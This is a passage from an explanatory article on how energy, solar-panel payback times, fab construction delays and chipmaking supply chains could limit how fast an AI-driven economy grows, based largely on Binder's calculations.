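AI is still far from this limit because it can draw on energy from the rest of the economy. Building enough solar farms to supply 100 GW on average would take about 1,375 billion kWh, or 5% of the world's electricity use in 2024. That 100 GW is about five times what AI-focused data centres drew on average in 2025. These data centres' electricity use would have to double a little over seven times to match the world's present use. Long before then, they would compete for power with homes and other industries,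 which might object to higher prices.

Fossil fuels could also support faster growth for a while. Binder calculates that the present American power sector generates enough electricity in about a month to supply the energy for its own expansion. But gas plants need turbines and a steady supply of fuel, and he estimates that building the factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use most of the world's oil reserves. For the economy as a whole, he calculates a maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year with fossil fuels and 0.45 with solar power and four-hour batteries, or doubling times of about 11 and 18 months. A four-hour battery wouldn't keep a fab running through the night, so a solar economy with many fabs would probably grow more slowly than that.

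### Could lighter solar panels remove the limit?

Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months doesn't need such durable panels. Binder therefore designs a system that has to last only one year, with thin plastic panels, cheap iron-based batteries and 1,000 km power lines. The system takes about 10 days to produce as much energy as was used to make its materials. When he includes the factories that make the parts and the delays in building them, the system could double every 16 days.

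This would reverse the comparison between chips and their power supply. Building enough of these panels, batteries and lines for one accelerator would take about 350 kWh (1.4 kW × 24 hours × 10.4 days), less than the 500 kWh for the accelerator. If the fleet doubled every two months, building the power supply would take 14% of all energy, while making chips and building fabs would take 50%. The share for chips and fabs could be from 32 to 65%, depending on K. The missing data on tools would matter a great deal in this future. Robots might also build lighter fabs, which would lower the share.

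The design depends on technology that nobody yet makes at scale, above all panels with two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but argues that a payback time of around ten days is fairly robust because many parts contribute to it. The system also needs chips, because its power converters contain silicon switches. The fabs that make these switches are the third-largest item in his estimate of the burden from building factories, so solar power would grow more slowly if fabs were slow to build.

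Minerals would run short much later. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the panels contain, would run out at around 100 terawatts, more than five times the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Binder thinks that seawater could supply more iodine and that other designs could avoid caesium.

### What could slow growth even with plenty of energy?

The supply of chipmaking tools could limit growth more than energy does. Fabs can't make the mirrors, lasers, pumps and robots that new fabs need. These come from thousands of suppliers, which would also have to expand. Binder finds that free energy would raise the maximum growth rate of today's economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit it. He also thinks silicon chips could plausibly limit growth more than energy does, since their supply chains are long and hard to analyse from basic physics.

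Binder puts the payback time for computing at 0.028 years, or about ten days. This is how long computers would have to run to supply the computing needed, directly and through suppliers, to make more computers. It includes no construction time, so it isn't evidence that anyone could double the number of fabs in ten days. It also measures something different from the energy break-even time used above for an accelerator, although that figure is similar, at 15 days (0.0408 years).

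Delays also slow growth, and extra energy doesn't remove them. In Binder's model, an average wait of one year for new buildings cuts the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.60 a year, and a two-year wait cuts it to 0.49. The average wait is about half the construction time, because builders use some materials near the end. A fab that takes two to three years to build would therefore have an average wait of 12 to 18 months, plus one to two years to reach full output.

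A wafer then spends three months or more in the fab. If the fleet doubled every two months, it would almost triple in three months (2^1.5 ≈ 2.8). Spare machines could shorten the time wafers spend waiting between steps, but not the steps themselves.

Developing a new node, building the capacity and reaching full production takes even longer, five to seven years according to TSMC. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, often tells investors that there are "no shortcuts", though he has an interest in stressing this when they ask about new competitors. AI might speed up the research, and a company could copy an existing node instead of waiting for a new one. Copying would still require experienced engineers, or AI that had learned what they know, because a fab with the right tools can produce mostly faulty chips.

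More efficient computing would loosen the energy limit without new power stations. 80,000 Hours, which published the Shulman interview, points out that a human brain runs on 20 watts. An H100, including its share of the server's power, draws 70 times as much. If chips came closer to the brain's efficiency, each solar farm could support far more AI work, and the supply of chips would matter more than the supply of power.
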